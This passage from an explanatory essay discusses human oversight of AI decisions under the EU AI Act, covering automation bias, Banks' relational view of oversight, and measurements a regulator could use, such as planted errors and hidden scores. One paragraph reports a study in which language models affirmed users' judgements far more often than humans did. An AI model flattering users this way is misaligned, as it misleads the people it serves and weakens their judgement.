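If legislators abolished the duty because reviewers often fail, agencies might simply remove the reviewers, as the Australian government did with Robodebt, instead of adopting Green's tests. A law could require a human reviewer and also require the agency to show that the review works.

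### A duty to be aware

Laux and Ruschemeier think Article 14 of the AI Act is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, and automation bias is the only one the Act names. The European Parliament had acknowledged in an earlier opinion that a human in the loop isn't a feasible corrective in every case, and that relying on AI can deprive people of chances to build their skills. The explanatory text of the final Act no longer discusses automation bias.

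Their main criticism is that the duty falls on the wrong party, or on only one of the parties that should bear it. Providers must enable reviewers to stay aware of automation bias, but the bias occurs in the deployer's office. A software company can put a warning next to the fraud score, but it can't reduce a quota of forty claims or protect a caseworker whose manager punishes overrides. Awareness also doesn't change the software's design, such as a screen that makes approving easier than objecting.

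Awareness may help, but the experiments suggest that it isn't enough. Skitka's students and the physicians in Pakistan still accepted many errors after a warning or training. Awareness could also backfire, since a caseworker who constantly worries about deferring might override correct scores more often. Laux and Ruschemeier note that people are also prone to *algorithm aversion*, an unreasonable distrust of automated advice, but the Act doesn't mention it.

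The duty would also be hard to enforce. To prove that automation bias affected a decision, a regulator would need to know what an unbiased reviewer would have decided, and for many decisions there is no agreed answer. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards for applying the Act refer to current research on automation bias and hold both providers and deployers accountable. They also ask whether the law should regulate automation bias as a risk in itself, which would cover causes such as workload and screen design.

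The 2026 changes, however, weakened the Act's general requirement on training. The Act originally required organisations to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. The European Parliament and Council changed it to require only measures that support such understanding, because they thought the stricter version was too burdensome, particularly for small firms. Article 26 protects the welfare office's claimants better because it specifically requires overseers to have the necessary training.

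### The people around the system

Banks (2026) argues in *Humans-around-the-loop* that both the research and the AI Act focus too much on one person overseeing one system. Banks says expertise comes from working with other people, so good oversight depends on the relationships that professionals who use a system have with each other, with its developers, and with the people it affects.

A caseworker who is unsure about three nights a week might once have asked a colleague. A precise score or a fluent summary can make asking seem unnecessary, and both caseworkers then lose a chance to learn. Banks adds that AI may make people less willing to hear criticism, citing a study in which leading language models affirmed users' judgements 49 percent more often than humans did. Users preferred and trusted the models that affirmed them.

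Caseworkers' relationships with developers matter because caseworkers usually can't change the system, and the developers who can may not know how farms pay their staff. Banks wants developers to study the workplace as well as consulting individual experts, and wants professionals to help select data and monitor models.

Robodebt fits this account, since staff who recognised the problem couldn't get their superiors to act. Still, Banks offers a theory and doesn't test whether closer working relationships reduce deference. Colleagues can also reinforce each other's mistakes, especially if they all use the same system. An agency could test the idea by having some teams discuss difficult claims every week and checking whether they catch more planted errors than other teams.

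### What a regulator could measure

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that traditional compliance testing can't easily deal with a requirement like Article 14. An inspector with a checklist can confirm that an override button exists, but not that people use it well. The problem isn't only European, since Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa already have similar, less specific requirements. A regulator could combine several measurements, because each misses something:

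| Measurement | What it could reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Workload, time per case, training and authority | Whether a proper check is possible | Whether anyone catches errors |
| Decisions on claims with known answers | Errors caught and correct answers spoiled | Judgement calls |
| Decisions with the score shown or hidden at random | How much the score influences decisions | Whether the influence is good |
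| Appeals, plus a random sample of closed files | Harm that got past the reviewer | Errors the files don't show |
| Time from repeated overrides to a fix | Whether anyone acts on what reviewers find | Faults that reviewers never notice |

In the test with known answers, about 100 planted errors, spread across the office, would be enough to estimate the office's detection rate to within roughly 10 percentage points. The rate at which caseworkers override correct recommendations is much lower, so it has to be measured more precisely. If it is about 3 percent, the regulator needs around 1,100 correct recommendations to estimate it to within one percentage point. Closed claims could supply most of them.

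Suppose the caseworkers catch 40 percent of the system's errors and wrongly change 3 percent of its correct answers, a ratio of about 13. If the system is right 95 percent of the time, the ratio must exceed 19 for their review to improve accuracy, so the office falls short. But if missing an error does ten times as much harm as changing a correct answer, the ratio only has to exceed 1.9, and the office easily passes. The regulator's standard therefore has to state how much weight it gives each kind of mistake.

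Hiding the score in randomly chosen cases would give courts better evidence of how much caseworkers rely on it than measuring how often they agree with it. If caseworkers stop payment on 90 percent of high-scoring claims when they see the score and on 60 percent when they don't, the score is changing at least 30 percent of those decisions. The Dane County trial used a similar method with real defendants, so a working institution can use it.

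For judgement calls, the regulator could give the same open case to several caseworkers separately and show only some of them the system's recommendation. If the caseworkers who don't see it split evenly on whether three nights counts as living together, and nearly all of those who do see it agree, the software is settling a question that the law left to people.
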